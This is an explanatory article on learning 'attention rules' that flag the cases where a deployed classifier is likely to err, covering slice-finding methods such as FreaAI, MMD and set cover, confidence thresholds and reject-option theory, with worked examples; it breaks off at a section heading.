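# Attention rules: learning where a deployed machine learning model is likely to be wrong

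## What an attention rule is and how it is scored

An attention rule is a readable condition on the inputs of a machine learning model that marks the cases the model is likely to get wrong. Analysts learn the condition from mistakes the model has already made. If a model is wrong unusually often about customers aged 60 or over, then "age is 60 or more" can be an attention rule, and the business can have a person check those cases before it acts on the model's output. Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, a preprint about keeping the error rate of models in business use acceptably low. The term is unrelated to the "attention" mechanism inside neural networks. The practical value of such rules depends on whether they can hold a business's error rate within its chosen limit,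 and how much human work that takes.

### A good average with a weak spot inside it

The models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes the features of a case, meaning its recorded properties (such as a customer's age or the length of a text), and outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "will default" or "will not default". Many classifiers also assign a probability to the label, called the model's confidence. The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of its labels that are right. Accuracy is an average over all the cases the model labels, so a model with high accuracy can still often be wrong on some kinds of cases.

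*FreaAI* (2021), a paper by Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici of IBM Research, illustrates the problem with a bank's text classifier that is 98% accurate overall but does poorly on short descriptions from commercial accounts. To use invented numbers, suppose the model mislabels 200 of 10,000 descriptions. Suppose also that 300 of the descriptions are short and commercial, and that 120 of the errors are among them. The model is then wrong on 40% of the short commercial descriptions and about 0.8% of the rest, so commercial clients who write tersely get bad service even though overall accuracy is 98%.

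A group like "short description and commercial account" is a slice, a set of cases defined by conditions on a few features. Each condition gives a range for a numeric feature or a list of allowed values for a categorical one, and a case must meet all the conditions to be in the slice. One hypothetical slice in the work of Ackerman and colleagues contains people of certain races who have between 10 and 13 years of work experience. Slices use few features so that a person can picture who is in them. Google researchers were working on the same problem in parallel. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Whang and colleagues (2019) also started from the point that overall performance can fail to reflect performance on smaller subsets. They preferred readable slices to the arbitrary groups that clustering produces because users can act on readable slices more easily.

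Keeping rules readable limits what they can describe. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for comparing language models, notes that early "slice finding" methods often depended on someone having recorded the right categories in the data. If the bank never stored the type of account, these methods cannot find a slice defined by it, however badly the model does on commercial clients. Later methods get around this by grouping examples whose learned numerical representations are similar. But the groups they find may not match any condition a person could write down, and an attention rule is supposed to be such a condition.

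The IBM line of work grew out of software testing. In 2019 Barash and colleagues applied methods for planning tests of ordinary software to machine learning. They described the business requirements as combinations of feature values, mapped those combinations to the model's data, and looked for the combinations where the model was weak. They tried this on three real cases. FreaAI, listed on IBM Research's *Marcel Zalmanovici* page under the 2020 conference of the AAAI (an artificial intelligence society), automated the search for weak slices by fitting small decision trees to the model's errors.

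Ackerman and colleagues describe a new problem that automation created. FreaAI may return several thousand slices, many of them overlapping. Each has a statistically significant excess of errors but usually contains only a small part of the total. Flagging every case in any of these slices would often flag a large share of the dataset, and nobody could understand a condition with several thousand clauses. The 2023 proposal was to choose some of the slices, join them with "or", and cap the number of cases that the combined condition may flag.

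### What a usable rule needs

A team learns a rule from build data, which are cases where the team has the features and already knows whether the model's label was right. The team can then apply the rule to any other dataset with the same features. The cases that satisfy the rule are called the attention set, or flagged cases. The budget is the largest share of cases that the rule may flag. Ackerman and colleagues suggest a budget of about 10%, and they used at most 20% in their experiments.

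Without a budget, a rule could catch every error by flagging every case, but people would then have to review everything, and the model was meant to save them that time. A useful rule flags only a small share of cases, and the error rate is much higher among those cases than among the rest.

The rule also has to be repeatable: it must give the same answer for the same case each time, and it must carry over to cases that nobody had seen when the team wrote it. The link between the rule's condition and the errors has to hold on those new cases. Flagging a consistent share of cases is easy and worth little, because a random 5% sample will contain about 5% of any dataset, but its cases are no more likely to be errors than the rest. For the link to hold, the method assumes that new cases come from the same population as the build data. Even if they do, the budget is enforced only on the build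 data, so on new data the rule may flag more cases than the business planned for, or none.

Finally, the rule must work without the true label. A team might notice that the model is especially bad on customers who do in fact default, but it cannot use a rule that flags defaulters, because nobody knows who they are at the moment of decision. True labels are often hard and costly to obtain even afterwards, for instance where they require expert judgment, as *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* (2021), another IBM paper, points out. The rule should therefore need labels only in the build data and use only the features of each new case.

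A confidence threshold ("flag every case where the model's confidence is 0.2 or less") also meets these conditions, and the 2023 definition is broad enough to count it as an attention rule. But Ackerman and colleagues prefer rules made of slices, because a slice rule needs only the record of the model's right and wrong answers, not access to the model, and because a threshold can select doubtful cases but does not help people understand what they have in common. Whether slice rules also find more errors than a threshold does is an empirical question.

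### What to do with a flagged case

Ackerman and colleagues name three uses for an attention set. The first is diagnosis, in which a developer examines the flagged cases in the build data, works out which feature values make a case hard to classify, and improves the model. A rule written in terms of features gives the developer a starting point. Methods such as SHAP, which divides a model's output into contributions from each feature, can help show which features contributed most to the errors.

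The other two uses apply to new cases and leave the model unchanged. The business can send each flagged case to a person, who judges whether the model's label is correct. Or it can automatically replace the model's label for flagged cases with a fixed default, either a constant ("treat as high risk") or a simple if-then rule.

These ideas predate 2023. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* (2019) describes rules that developers write by hand to catch likely errors while a model is running. One rule fires on "flickering", where the model detects an object in a video, loses it, and detects it again a moment later. The suggested responses include returning control to a human operator, having a person relabel the frames so that the model can learn from them, and applying a simple automatic correction. The main difference is that a model assertion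 starts from a developer's idea of what an error looks like, while an attention rule starts from a list of errors.

Ackerman and colleagues did not test any of the three uses. They measured how well various procedures find errors, and they state that their work does not cover what people do with the flagged cases. Their results are therefore direct evidence of how many errors a rule can flag for review, but only indirect evidence of how many errors a business ends up with.

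### Scoring a rule on 1,000 cases

In a toy example from Ackerman and colleagues, the build data has 1,000 cases and the model gets 50 of them wrong. The base error rate, the share of errors before anyone applies a rule, is 5%. With a budget of 5%, the best available rule flags 37 cases, of which 13 are errors. With a budget of 10%, the best rule flags 99 cases, of which 21 are errors. The first rule leaves part of its budget unused because a rule can only add whole slices, and adding another may put the total over budget.

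Let N be the number of cases, M the number of errors, n the number of flagged cases and m the number of flagged errors. All the scores are computed from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | n | 37 | 99 |
| Flagged errors | m | 13 | 21 |
| Error concentration | m / n | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| Error coverage | m / M | 26% | 42% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 2m / (n + M) | 0.299 | 0.282 |
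| Error rate among unflagged cases | (M − m) / (N − n) | 37/963 = 3.84% | 29/901 = 3.22% |
| Error rate if every flagged error is corrected | (M − m) / N | 37/1,000 = 3.7% | 29/1,000 = 2.9% |

Error concentration is the share of flagged cases that are errors, called precision elsewhere in machine learning. Under the smaller budget a reviewer reads just under three cases for each error found, and under the larger one nearly five. Someone who picked cases at random would read twenty. Returns fall faster than the average for the larger budget suggests. Going from 37 to 99 flagged cases adds 62 cases but only 8 errors, so each extra error takes almost eight reviews, which is still far fewer than with random picking.

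Error coverage, or recall, is the share of the model's errors that the rule flags. A random selection of 10% of the cases would cover about 10% of the errors whatever the base error rate, so coverage allows a fair comparison between datasets. Comparing concentration between datasets is unfair, because a rule for a model that errs on 1% of cases will usually have a lower concentration than a rule for a model that errs on 10%, even if both rules are equally good at telling errors from correct answers.

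The two measures pull against each other, and the harmonic mean combines them in one number. Ackerman and colleagues define it as

H = 2 × coverage × concentration / (coverage + concentration),

which simplifies to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean stays low if either of its parts is low, and that is the reason to use it. The rule "flag everything" has a coverage of 100% and a concentration of 5%. The ordinary average of those is a flattering 52.5%, while the harmonic mean is about 0.095.

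The smaller attention set scores higher on this measure, 0.299 to 0.282, and Ackerman and colleagues take that as a sign that it may be the better choice. It may well be the wrong choice for a business that has to meet an error limit, because the harmonic mean gives equal weight to the reviewer's time and the errors found, and doesn't include a limit. The smaller set leaves 37 errors outside the rule, eight more than the larger set. A business that has promised its customers an error rate of 3% will care far more about those eight errors than about a difference of 0.017 in H.

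The last two rows of the table give the error rates relevant to such a promise, for two ways of handling flagged cases. If the business removes the flagged cases and acts only on the rest, the remaining error rate is the number of unflagged errors divided by the number of unflagged cases, 3.84% or 3.22%. This is below the base error rate exactly when the concentration is above it, so a rule that flags at random leaves the rate unchanged. If instead someone corrects every flagged error and the business acts on all 1,000 cases, the rate is the number of unflagged errors divided by 1,000, 3.7% or 2.9%. This second rate can never be higher than the first, but it is more optimistic because it assumes that the correction never fails.

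Neither formula covers the use of a fixed default on flagged cases. Suppose the model has only two labels and the default reverses its answer on those cases. Under the 5% budget, this repairs 13 errors but spoils 24 correct labels, so the total rises from 50 errors to 61. The total rises because most of the flagged labels are right, even though the 35% concentration of errors is seven times the base error rate. A default reduces the total only if it is wrong on 12 or fewer of the 37 flagged cases, since the model was wrong on 13.

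The promised limit of 3% allows 30 errors in 1,000 cases. In the example, only human review under the 10% budget meets this limit, leaving 29 errors if the reviewer is perfect. Removing the flagged cases leaves the error rate too high under either budget, as does correcting them under the 5% budget. The catch rate, which is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects, must be at least 20 out of 21, or about 95%. The reviewer also sees 78 flagged cases that the model got right. Changing one of those to a wrong label adds one to the final error count, just as missing an error does, so the reviewer can make at most one mistake of either kind in all 99 reviews.

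## How rules are learned from a model's past errors

Methods for learning attention rules treat the build data as a table, with one row per case and an extra column recording whether the model labelled that case correctly. They then search for conditions on the features under which the model is wrong unusually often.

The build data should consist of cases the model did not see in training, because models usually make far fewer mistakes on their training cases. For one dataset in *FreaAI*, the model has to identify the copyist from page-layout measurements of a twelfth-century Bible. It was right on 97.9% of the test records. On the training records, the confidence interval for its accuracy (the range in which the true figure plausibly lies) started at 99.92%. A learner with only the training records would have had hardly any errors to learn from.

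### Fitting small trees to the errors

FreaAI, IBM's slice-finding software, fits a decision tree to every combination of one, two or three features. On the Adult dataset, a US census table with 13 features, that makes 13 + 78 + 286 = 377 trees. With 28 features it makes 3,682. The IBM team didn't go beyond three features. Most faults in ordinary software involve only a few variables, and the team noticed the same pattern in its machine learning data. Each extra condition also leaves fewer cases in a slice, and so less evidence that the model is really weak there.

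A decision tree divides the cases in two by a condition on one feature, such as "the description has at most 20 characters", and then divides each part in the same way. At each step it uses the condition that best separates the model's errors from its correct answers. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share q of the cases are errors, it equals 2q(1 − q). This is zero if the group contains only errors or only correct answers, and is highest, at 0.5, if it contains half of each. The tree uses the condition that gives the lowest average impurity over the two parts, weighted by their sizes.

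In the same invented example, the bank's text classifier makes 200 errors in 10,000 descriptions, and 120 of those errors are among the 300 short commercial descriptions. In total, 1,500 descriptions are short, with 130 errors, and 2,000 are commercial, with 135 errors. The impurity of the whole dataset is 0.0392. Dividing by length lowers the average impurity to 0.0376, while dividing by account type lowers it only to 0.0381, so the tree divides by length first. It then divides the short descriptions by account type, which separates out the 300 short commercial descriptions, with an error rate of 40%. The error rate is 8.7% for all short descriptions and 6.8% for all commercial ones.

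FreaAI doesn't use the tree's own predictions. It takes the leaves, which are the groups at the ends of the branches, and keeps those with enough cases and low enough model accuracy. By default, the model's accuracy on a leaf must be at least 4 percentage points below the lower end of the confidence interval for its overall accuracy. On Adult, that interval started at 84.5%, so the cut-off was about 80.5%.

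The minimum size is less clear. *FreaAI* gives it as two cases or 0.5% of the number of errors, whichever is larger, but its results fit a figure of 5%. The model made about 2,170 errors on the Adult test data, and the smallest slice in the results has 108 cases, about 5% of that number. A minimum of 0.5% would allow slices of about 11 cases.

### Testing a slice against chance

The model can do badly on a small slice by bad luck. FreaAI therefore works out how often the model would do this badly on a random set of cases of the same size. Let N be the number of cases in the dataset and K the number that the model got right. Let n be the number of cases in the slice and k the number it got right there. If someone drew n cases at random from the whole dataset, the probability of getting k or fewer correct ones would be

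p = Σ C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n), summed over x from 0 to k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. This is the lower tail of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws in which no case can come up twice. A low p means that a random draw would rarely look so bad. The original version of FreaAI kept slices with p below 0.05, and Ackerman and colleagues required p below 0.01.

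The IBM team's worked example uses a German credit dataset with 300 test records, of which the model got 230 right (76.7%). One slice contains the 21 records with a particular credit-history code, and the model got 14 of those right (66.7%). A random draw of 21 records would contain 16.1 correct ones on average, about two more than the slice. The formula gives p ≈ 0.19, meaning that nearly one random draw in five would contain 14 or fewer correct records, so FreaAI rejects the slice. To pass at the 0.05 threshold, a slice of 21 records would need 12 or fewer correct.

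The same accuracy is stronger evidence in a larger slice. With 28 correct out of 42, p falls to about 0.076. The paper reports this case as significant with p = 0.04, but its formula gives the higher figure. With 42 correct out of 63, p is about 0.03, which meets the original threshold but not the stricter one.

A significance test can filter out slices that are probably noise, but a very low p-value doesn't make a slice useful for an attention rule. On Adult, FreaAI found that the model was right on only 79.7% of the 8,538 people aged 33 to 64, with a p-value below 10^-100. But this slice is 58% of the test data, so a rule that flagged it would exceed any sensible budget. Another slice contains 122 people with a capital gain between 3,942 and 4,934. The model was right on 68.8% of them, so errors are more concentrated there than in the age slice. This slice has a much higher p-value and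 would fit easily into any budget, but it contains only about 38 of the model's roughly 2,170 errors.

The test also doesn't reliably reject very small slices. If a model is wrong on 3% of all cases, a slice of three cases with two errors has a p-value of about 0.003 and passes even the stricter threshold. The formula treats each slice as if it had been picked before anyone looked at the errors, but the tree picks slices because of their errors. The IBM team calls the test an initial sanity check, and in 2021 they had not yet corrected for the large number of slices they were testing.

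### Shrinking an interval on one feature

FreaAI's second way of finding slices works on one numeric feature at a time. It begins with the shortest interval that contains a given share of the feature's values, say 90%. It then shortens the interval until it contains 5% less of the data and compares the model's accuracy on the two intervals. If accuracy falls, FreaAI has found a smaller range on which the model does worse. If accuracy rises, the model must be weak in at least one of the two strips cut from the ends, so FreaAI checks those. It then drops the densest range of values and repeats the procedure on the rest, until about 10% of the records remain.

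The IBM team shows one round of this on recordings of frog calls, where the model predicts the frog's family. For one acoustic feature, the interval from −0.077 to 0.273 contains 90% of the values, and the model is right on 98.40% of those records. The interval from −0.046 to 0.269 contains 85%, with an accuracy of 98.58%. Accuracy is higher in the narrower interval, so FreaAI checks the two strips left out of it, from −0.077 to −0.046 and from 0.269 to 0.273. The two accuracies imply that the strips together contain about 108 records and five errors, an accuracy of about 95%. The cut-off on this dataset is about 93.4%, so a strip will be reported only if it contains most of the five errors.

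FreaAI builds a two-feature slice by searching a second feature within a range it has already found. On Adult, it narrowed the slice of people aged 33 to 64 to those who also work 41 to 99 hours a week. Accuracy within the slice fell from 79.7% to 74.9%, and the slice shrank from 58% of the test data to about 21%. The smaller slice still contains around 35% of the errors.

The IBM team also tried clustering, which groups similar records without looking at any feature in particular. Clustering found groups on which the model did badly, but the team could only identify some features that were more prominent in those groups than elsewhere, which did not give users a condition to act on.

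### From many slices to one rule

FreaAI produces a large surplus of slices even on a small dataset. In another version of the frog-call task, the model names the species. It was right on 96.9% of 2,159 test records and so made about 67 errors. FreaAI's trees found 1,470 slices, about 22 per error, even counting only slices on one or two features. At the stricter threshold of 0.01, 889 slices remained, with about 100 records each on average, so an average record lies in about 42 of them.

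Most of these slices describe the same errors in slightly different ways. If one slice contains the calls with a feature value above 0.50 and another contains those above 0.52, flagging the second as well as the first adds nothing. Whoever builds the rule needs to know what each slice would add to those already in the rule.

Ackerman and colleagues treat this as a version of the set-cover problem, a standard computer science problem of choosing a few sets that together contain all the items of interest, which here are the model's errors. The algorithm builds the rule one slice at a time. For each remaining slice, it counts how many errors and how many correctly labelled cases the slice would add to the rule, ignoring cases the rule already flags. It adds the slice with the highest ratio of new errors to new correct cases, then recounts. It stops when the next slice would take the rule over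 budget.

Their simpler alternative, rank order, adds slices from the highest rank down, without recounting, until the budget runs out. FreaAI computes each slice's rank, a number between 0 and 1, from the slice's size and error concentration, using a smooth curve fitted to all the slices it has found.

An invented example with a budget of 100 cases shows the difference:

| Slice | Cases | Errors | Correct cases | Errors per correct case |
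|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 14 | 26 | 0.54 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 45 | 0.33 |
| C | 50 | 9 | 41 | 0.22 |

Slices A and B share 20 cases, including 10 errors. C overlaps with neither. Suppose A ranks first, B second and C third.

Both methods begin with A. Rank order then adds B, which brings the rule to 80 cases and 19 errors, and stops because C would bring it to 130 cases. After adding A, set cover recounts what B and C would each add. B would add only 5 errors and 35 correct cases, a ratio of 0.14, because A already covers most of its errors. C still has a ratio of 0.22, so set cover adds C and ends with 90 cases and 23 errors. Reviewers read ten more cases than under rank order and see four more errors.

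Rank order works well if the groups don't overlap. Ackerman and colleagues point to a similar method in a 1996 paper on computer processors by Jacobsen, Rotenberg and Smith. A processor predicts which way a program will go at each branch in its code. The 1996 paper sorted the branches from most to least error-prone and took the worst ones as a low-confidence set. Each prediction belongs to exactly one branch, so the groups share no errors and nothing needs to be recounted after one is picked.

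Set cover does not always find the best rule, because it never undoes a choice. It can also leave much of the budget unused. Ackerman and colleagues compute one ordering of the slices for their largest budget and cut it short for smaller ones. In the example, the ordering is A, then C. A and C together exceed a budget of 80 cases, so set cover flags only A, which has 14 errors in 40 cases. Rank order can flag A and B, which have 19 errors in exactly 80 cases. A team with a fixed budget would benefit from trying several orderings at that budget and keeping the best.

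Recounting also weakens the protection from the earlier filters. FreaAI applies the minimum size and the significance test to whole slices, but set cover chooses a slice based only on the cases that the rule doesn't already cover. A slice of 100 cases may pass every test and then add one new error and no new correct cases. Its ratio of new errors to new correct cases is infinite, so set cover ranks it first because of a single case. A rule with several such additions will look better on the build data than on new cases.

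### Learning the rule one clause at a time

FreaAI finds all its slices first and chooses among them later. Several other learners build the rule directly by finding one good condition, setting aside the cases it covers, and looking for another among the cases that remain. The finished rule is again several conditions joined by "or".

*Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, which later papers call Machine Learning Model Diagnosis (MMD). Facebook tried it on its own software-engineering models. *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features*, Buchwinkler's master's thesis at Humboldt University in Berlin, describes how MMD works. MMD first lists simple conditions, called predicates. For each value that occurs in a categorical feature, the predicates are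 "equals this value" and "does not equal this value". For a numeric feature, they are "at most c" and "more than c" for a series of cut points c, spaced so that about the same number of cases falls between each neighbouring pair.

With 28 numeric features and nine cut points each, the catalogue has 504 predicates, which can form more than 126,000 pairs and many more triples. MMD therefore uses a beam search, which keeps only a short list of the best rules found so far. It adds one predicate to a rule on the list and scores the new rule, which replaces the worst rule on the list if it scores higher. With a list of five rules (an invented figure), trying every predicate on every rule takes about 2,500 trials. The search ends when no addition improves the list.

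This shortcut can miss errors that depend on a combination of conditions. Suppose a model does badly only on young customers with large loans, and about as well as usual on young customers in general and on large loans in general. Neither condition looks promising alone, so the search may drop both before it can combine them. FreaAI's trees partly share this weakness because they also choose conditions one at a time, but FreaAI at least fits a tree to every pair of features.

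MMD scores a rule by a weighted sum of its error concentration, its error coverage and a penalty for length, which keeps the rule readable. Concentration has the largest weight. If the best rule covers fewer errors than the user has asked for, MMD removes the cases it covers and searches again on the rest. Because of the length penalty, MMD may stop before it reaches the user's target.

The user thus gives MMD a target for error coverage, whereas Ackerman and colleagues start from a budget. For a business with a fixed number of reviewers this is an important difference, since MMD has no limit on the number of cases that the rule may flag. The number follows from the other quantities:

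share of cases flagged = error coverage × base error rate / error concentration.

When a model is wrong on 5% of cases, a rule that covers 60% of the errors flags 10% of all cases if its concentration is 30%, and 20% if its concentration is 15%. A team that uses a coverage target therefore doesn't know how much review work it has taken on until the rule is finished.

MMD builds predicates from every feature, so it becomes slow on tables with many columns. In *Leveraging Feature Bias for Scalable Misprediction Explanation of Machine Learning Models* (2023), Gesi, Shen and colleagues proposed a faster variant, the Bias Guided Misprediction Diagnoser. The values of many features are very unevenly distributed, and trained models often do badly on the rare values because they saw few examples of them. The variant uses this to narrow down the features it has to search, and Gesi and colleagues report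 that it cut diagnosis time by 92%. They also give the under-represented cases more weight when they retrain the model, so their method is partly a way of repairing it.

A search guided by rarity may miss errors on common cases. In the Adult dataset, people aged 33 to 64 make up more than half the records, yet the error rate for them is well above average. Models can also fail on typical cases because the recorded features lack the information needed to predict them correctly, and more examples would not help in those cases.

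Eberlein, Cito and Grunske (2025), in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, sped up rule learning in another way with a tool called MMDFast. It first fits a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, to the right-or-wrong column, and uses the forest only to rank the features. Each time a tree splits its cases by a feature, Gini impurity falls, and the feature's importance is its average contribution to these falls. MMDFast keeps only the three most important features.

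MMDFast then builds the rule in rounds. In each round it fits a decision tree of depth two to the remaining cases, so each path from the top of the tree to a leaf has at most two conditions. It scores the paths, adds the best one to the rule, and removes the cases that path covers. It stops when the rule covers 60% of the errors, unless the user sets another target. Set cover also ignores what the rule already covers, but it has to choose from a fixed list of slices, while MMDFast grows new ones to fit the remaining errors. The new slices can fit those errors more closely, but each round has fewer errors to learn from than the last.

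The score for a path is a weighted version of the harmonic mean:

F = (1 + β²) × concentration × coverage / (β² × concentration + coverage),

with β = 0.5 by default. At β = 1 this is the ordinary harmonic mean. Lower values favour concentration. A path with 40% concentration and 20% coverage scores 0.33 under the default, while one with 20% concentration and 40% coverage scores 0.22. The ordinary harmonic mean is 0.27 for both.

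Eberlein and colleagues illustrate the steps on about 50,000 records from Python projects, each with 28 features, where a model predicts whether merging two lines of work on a program will produce a conflict. The most important feature for the model's errors is the number of files changed on both sides, with a score of 0.18, followed by the number of commits (saved sets of changes) with 0.07 and the number of added lines with 0.066. MMDFast's rule flags a merge if at least one file was changed on both sides and there was more than one commit, or if more than 23 lines were added. MMD's rule also starts from files changed on both sides but adds the condition that more than two files were removed. MMDFast found its rule in under two seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for MMD.

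Two learners can thus produce different explanations for the same errors, and a developer shouldn't treat either as the cause. The cut after three features is also somewhat arbitrary. In the merge data, the duration of the work came fourth with a score of 0.061, just below the added lines at 0.066, so MMDFast can't use it in a rule. Gini importance is also known to be biased towards features with many distinct values. Buchwinkler tried two alternatives in the earlier thesis. Ranking the features with SHAP took longer than running the search on all of them. The other alternative, which measures how much worse the forest performs after a feature's values are shuffled, was slower than Gini importance and often led to much worse rules.

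Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, built their rules with SkopeRules, an open-source library for learning readable rules. Their models answer text questions or questions about images, so they first had to turn each question into a row of features, such as the words in it and the objects in the picture. One rule from an early version covers questions that start with "How many" and have an answer greater than 2.

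This produces thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to any given case. At the start of each round, the procedure selects 100 features using a chi-square test, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with errors. It then runs SkopeRules and accepts only rules with an error concentration of at least 60%. It removes the cases these rules cover and selects a new set of 100 features for the next round, so a feature that didn't help with the first errors can still help with later ones. It stops when it finds no more rules that meet the threshold, or after 50 rounds.

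Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of the labelled cases before the learning starts, and at the end they delete every rule whose concentration on those cases is below 60%. FreaAI's significance test uses the same cases from which the trees learned the slices. Checking on separate cases protects much better against rules that only fit the build data, as long as there are enough separate cases. If a rule covers only four of them, a single error can change whether it passes.

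The 60% threshold suits people who want to understand a model's weaknesses, since most of the examples they see will be real errors. It suits error control less well, because the procedure would discard a slice in which the model is wrong 30% of the time, even though such a slice is worth reviewing if the base error rate is 3%. Some of the rules could not be used for flagging at all, because Gao and colleagues also took features from the correct answers. One rule covers questions whose correct answer is an American state. A developer can learn from it that the model lacks knowledge about the states, but nobody can apply it to a new question without already knowing the answer.

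### What a learned rule has to beat

A learned rule is worth using only if it finds more errors than an easier method does with the same budget. Ackerman and colleagues compare their slice rules with three easier methods.

A random draw ignores the cases' features and flags a share of them equal to the budget. Ackerman and colleagues use a similar control to test the choice of slices, adding FreaAI's slices in random order until the budget runs out. This control should still find more errors than a random draw of cases, because each slice has an above-average error rate. Comparing this control with set cover shows how much of a rule's success comes from the slices themselves and how much from how the algorithm chooses among them.

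Worst-label filtering computes how often the model is wrong on the cases with each true label. It flags all the cases with the worst label, then adds those with the second worst, and continues as long as the total is within budget. If a model has only two labels, the first step usually exceeds the budget. Suppose 22% of customers default and the model does worst on them. With a budget of 20%, the method can't flag all the defaulters, and it can't flag only some of them. Ackerman and colleagues could form such a rule on only one of their four datasets, the copyist data, which has twelve labels. Even that rule could not run on new cases, since their true labels are unknown.

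The third method, a confidence threshold, is the most serious competitor. It sorts the build data by the model's confidence and picks the highest threshold that keeps the number of cases at or below it within the budget. With 1,000 cases and a budget of 10%, this is usually the 100th-lowest confidence. If cases 95 to 110 all have the same confidence, the threshold has to be lower than that value, and the rule flags 94 cases. If the model gives every case the same confidence, no threshold works. A model with two labels never has a confidence below 50% in the label it chose, so useful thresholds lie above that.

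A threshold can use almost the whole budget, because it adds cases one by one. The budget alone determines where to set it, so labelled errors are needed only to measure how many errors it catches. But a threshold relies on the model's own uncertainty. If the bank's classifier is confidently wrong about short commercial descriptions, the threshold will miss them, while a slice rule learned from past errors can still find them. When the model's errors come mostly from borderline cases scattered across many kinds of customers, no short list of slices will describe them well, and a threshold may find more of them for the same number of reviewed cases.

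## What theory says about keeping the error rate within a bound

When people review the flagged cases and the business then acts on every case, its final error rate is

base error rate × (1 − catch rate × error coverage) + overturn rate × share of cases that are flagged but correct.

The overturn rate is the share of correct flagged labels that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

In the toy example from Ackerman and colleagues, the larger rule flags 9.9% of cases and covers 42% of the errors. A perfect reviewer would lower the error rate from 5% to 2.9%, just inside a limit of 3%. A reviewer who catches only 80% of the flagged errors would leave 5% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.42) = 3.3%. If that reviewer also overturns 5% of the correct flagged labels, which make up 7.8% of all cases, this adds 0.05 × 7.8% = 0.39 percentage points, for a final rate of 3.7%. Both reviewer rates are invented, and real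 ones have to come from experiments with people.

The formula also gives the coverage a rule needs. Even if reviewers never overturn a correct label, the catch rate times the error coverage must be at least 1 − limit / base error rate. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 3% requires a product of 0.4, so a reviewer with an 80% catch rate needs a rule that covers half the errors. If the base error rate is 10%, the same reviewer needs a rule that covers 87.5% of the errors to reach 3%.

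### The best possible rule

The theory of when a classifier should withhold an answer is much older than attention rules. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of naming it. He assumed that the statistics of the noise were known, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) presented an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

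The rule is simple if the true probability of error is known for each case. If an error costs €20 and a review costs €2, the business should review every case whose error probability is above 10%. This assumes that the review always finds the right answer.

Many businesses can't put a price on an error but have an error limit or a review budget. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best rule has the same form in those situations, whatever the classifier. It flags the cases with the highest true error probability, down to some cut-off. If many cases lie exactly at the cut-off, it flags a random share of them. This is the best rule for a fixed budget because replacing a flagged case that has a 2% error probability with an unflagged one that has 15% finds more errors on average for the same number of reviews.

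The invented example below has 1,000 cases in three groups and 50 expected errors. The last two columns show the net reduction in errors if someone reviews the whole group.

| Group | Cases | Error probability | Expected errors | Removed by a perfect reviewer | Removed by a reviewer who catches 80% and overturns 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40% | 16 | 16 | 11.6 |
| B | 80 | 15% | 12 | 12 | 6.2 |
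| C | 880 | 2.5% | 22 | 22 | −25.3 |

With a perfect reviewer, the business reaches a 3% error rate by flagging all of A and 27 cases from B, 67 in total. It has to flag 200 cases to reach 2% and 600 to reach 1%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's general result that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. This means that flagging one more case removes, on average, a number of errors equal to that case's error probability. The best rule flags the most error-prone cases first, so each further review removes fewer errors.

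If the business instead removes the flagged cases and acts on the rest, it has to flag 84 cases to reach 3%. It then acts on the other 36 cases in B, although each has a 15% chance of being wrong. This rule is still the best one, because the limit applies to the average, and the many safe cases in C offset the risky ones in B.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more than the size of the budget. For a case with error probability r, review removes 0.8r errors on average and adds 0.05(1 − r), so it adds more errors than it removes if r is below 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. This reviewer should therefore see A and B but never C. After A and B are reviewed, about 32 errors remain in 1,000 cases. A larger budget can't bring the error rate below 3%, and reviewing all 1,000 cases would leave more errors than reviewing none.

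### When a slice rule can beat a confidence threshold

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's result assumes complete knowledge of probabilities that are usually unknown in practice. A confidence threshold uses the model's own estimate instead, which doesn't have to be accurate. Franc and colleagues showed that any score works if it puts the cases in the same order as their true error probabilities. For example, a model whose confidence is 99% where it is right 90% of the time, and 95% where it is right 80% of the time, is overconfident, but a threshold on its confidence still flags the cases most likely to be wrong. If the model's confidence gives the correct order, a slice rule can do no better than a threshold.

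A slice rule can find more errors than a confidence threshold if the model's confidence ranks cases wrongly in a way that depends on their features. For example, the invented bank classifier might be very confident about all 300 short commercial descriptions. If 300 cases can be reviewed, the threshold then selects only other descriptions, which contain just 80 of the 200 errors, while the slice rule finds the other 120. A slice rule is also the better choice if the model reports no confidence, because a threshold can't be used.

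If the 200 errors are instead spread evenly over all kinds of customers and texts, any slice of 300 descriptions contains about six of them, and only a threshold might do better.

A team can also combine the two. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this works better on remote-sensing images. The same idea should work with slices, so the bank could use a stricter confidence threshold for short commercial descriptions than for the rest.

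Franc and colleagues give two ways to learn an uncertainty score for any black-box classifier from examples of its errors. One fits a regression that predicts the classifier's loss on each case, and the other trains the score to rank cases well. They prove that both methods converge to the correct ranking as the number of examples grows. With unlimited data, a readable rule made of a few slices therefore can't find more errors than such a score, and may find fewer. A short rule may still do better when only a few dozen errors are known, because there is less to estimate, but these proofs don't settle whether it does.

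### How close a greedy search comes to the best slices

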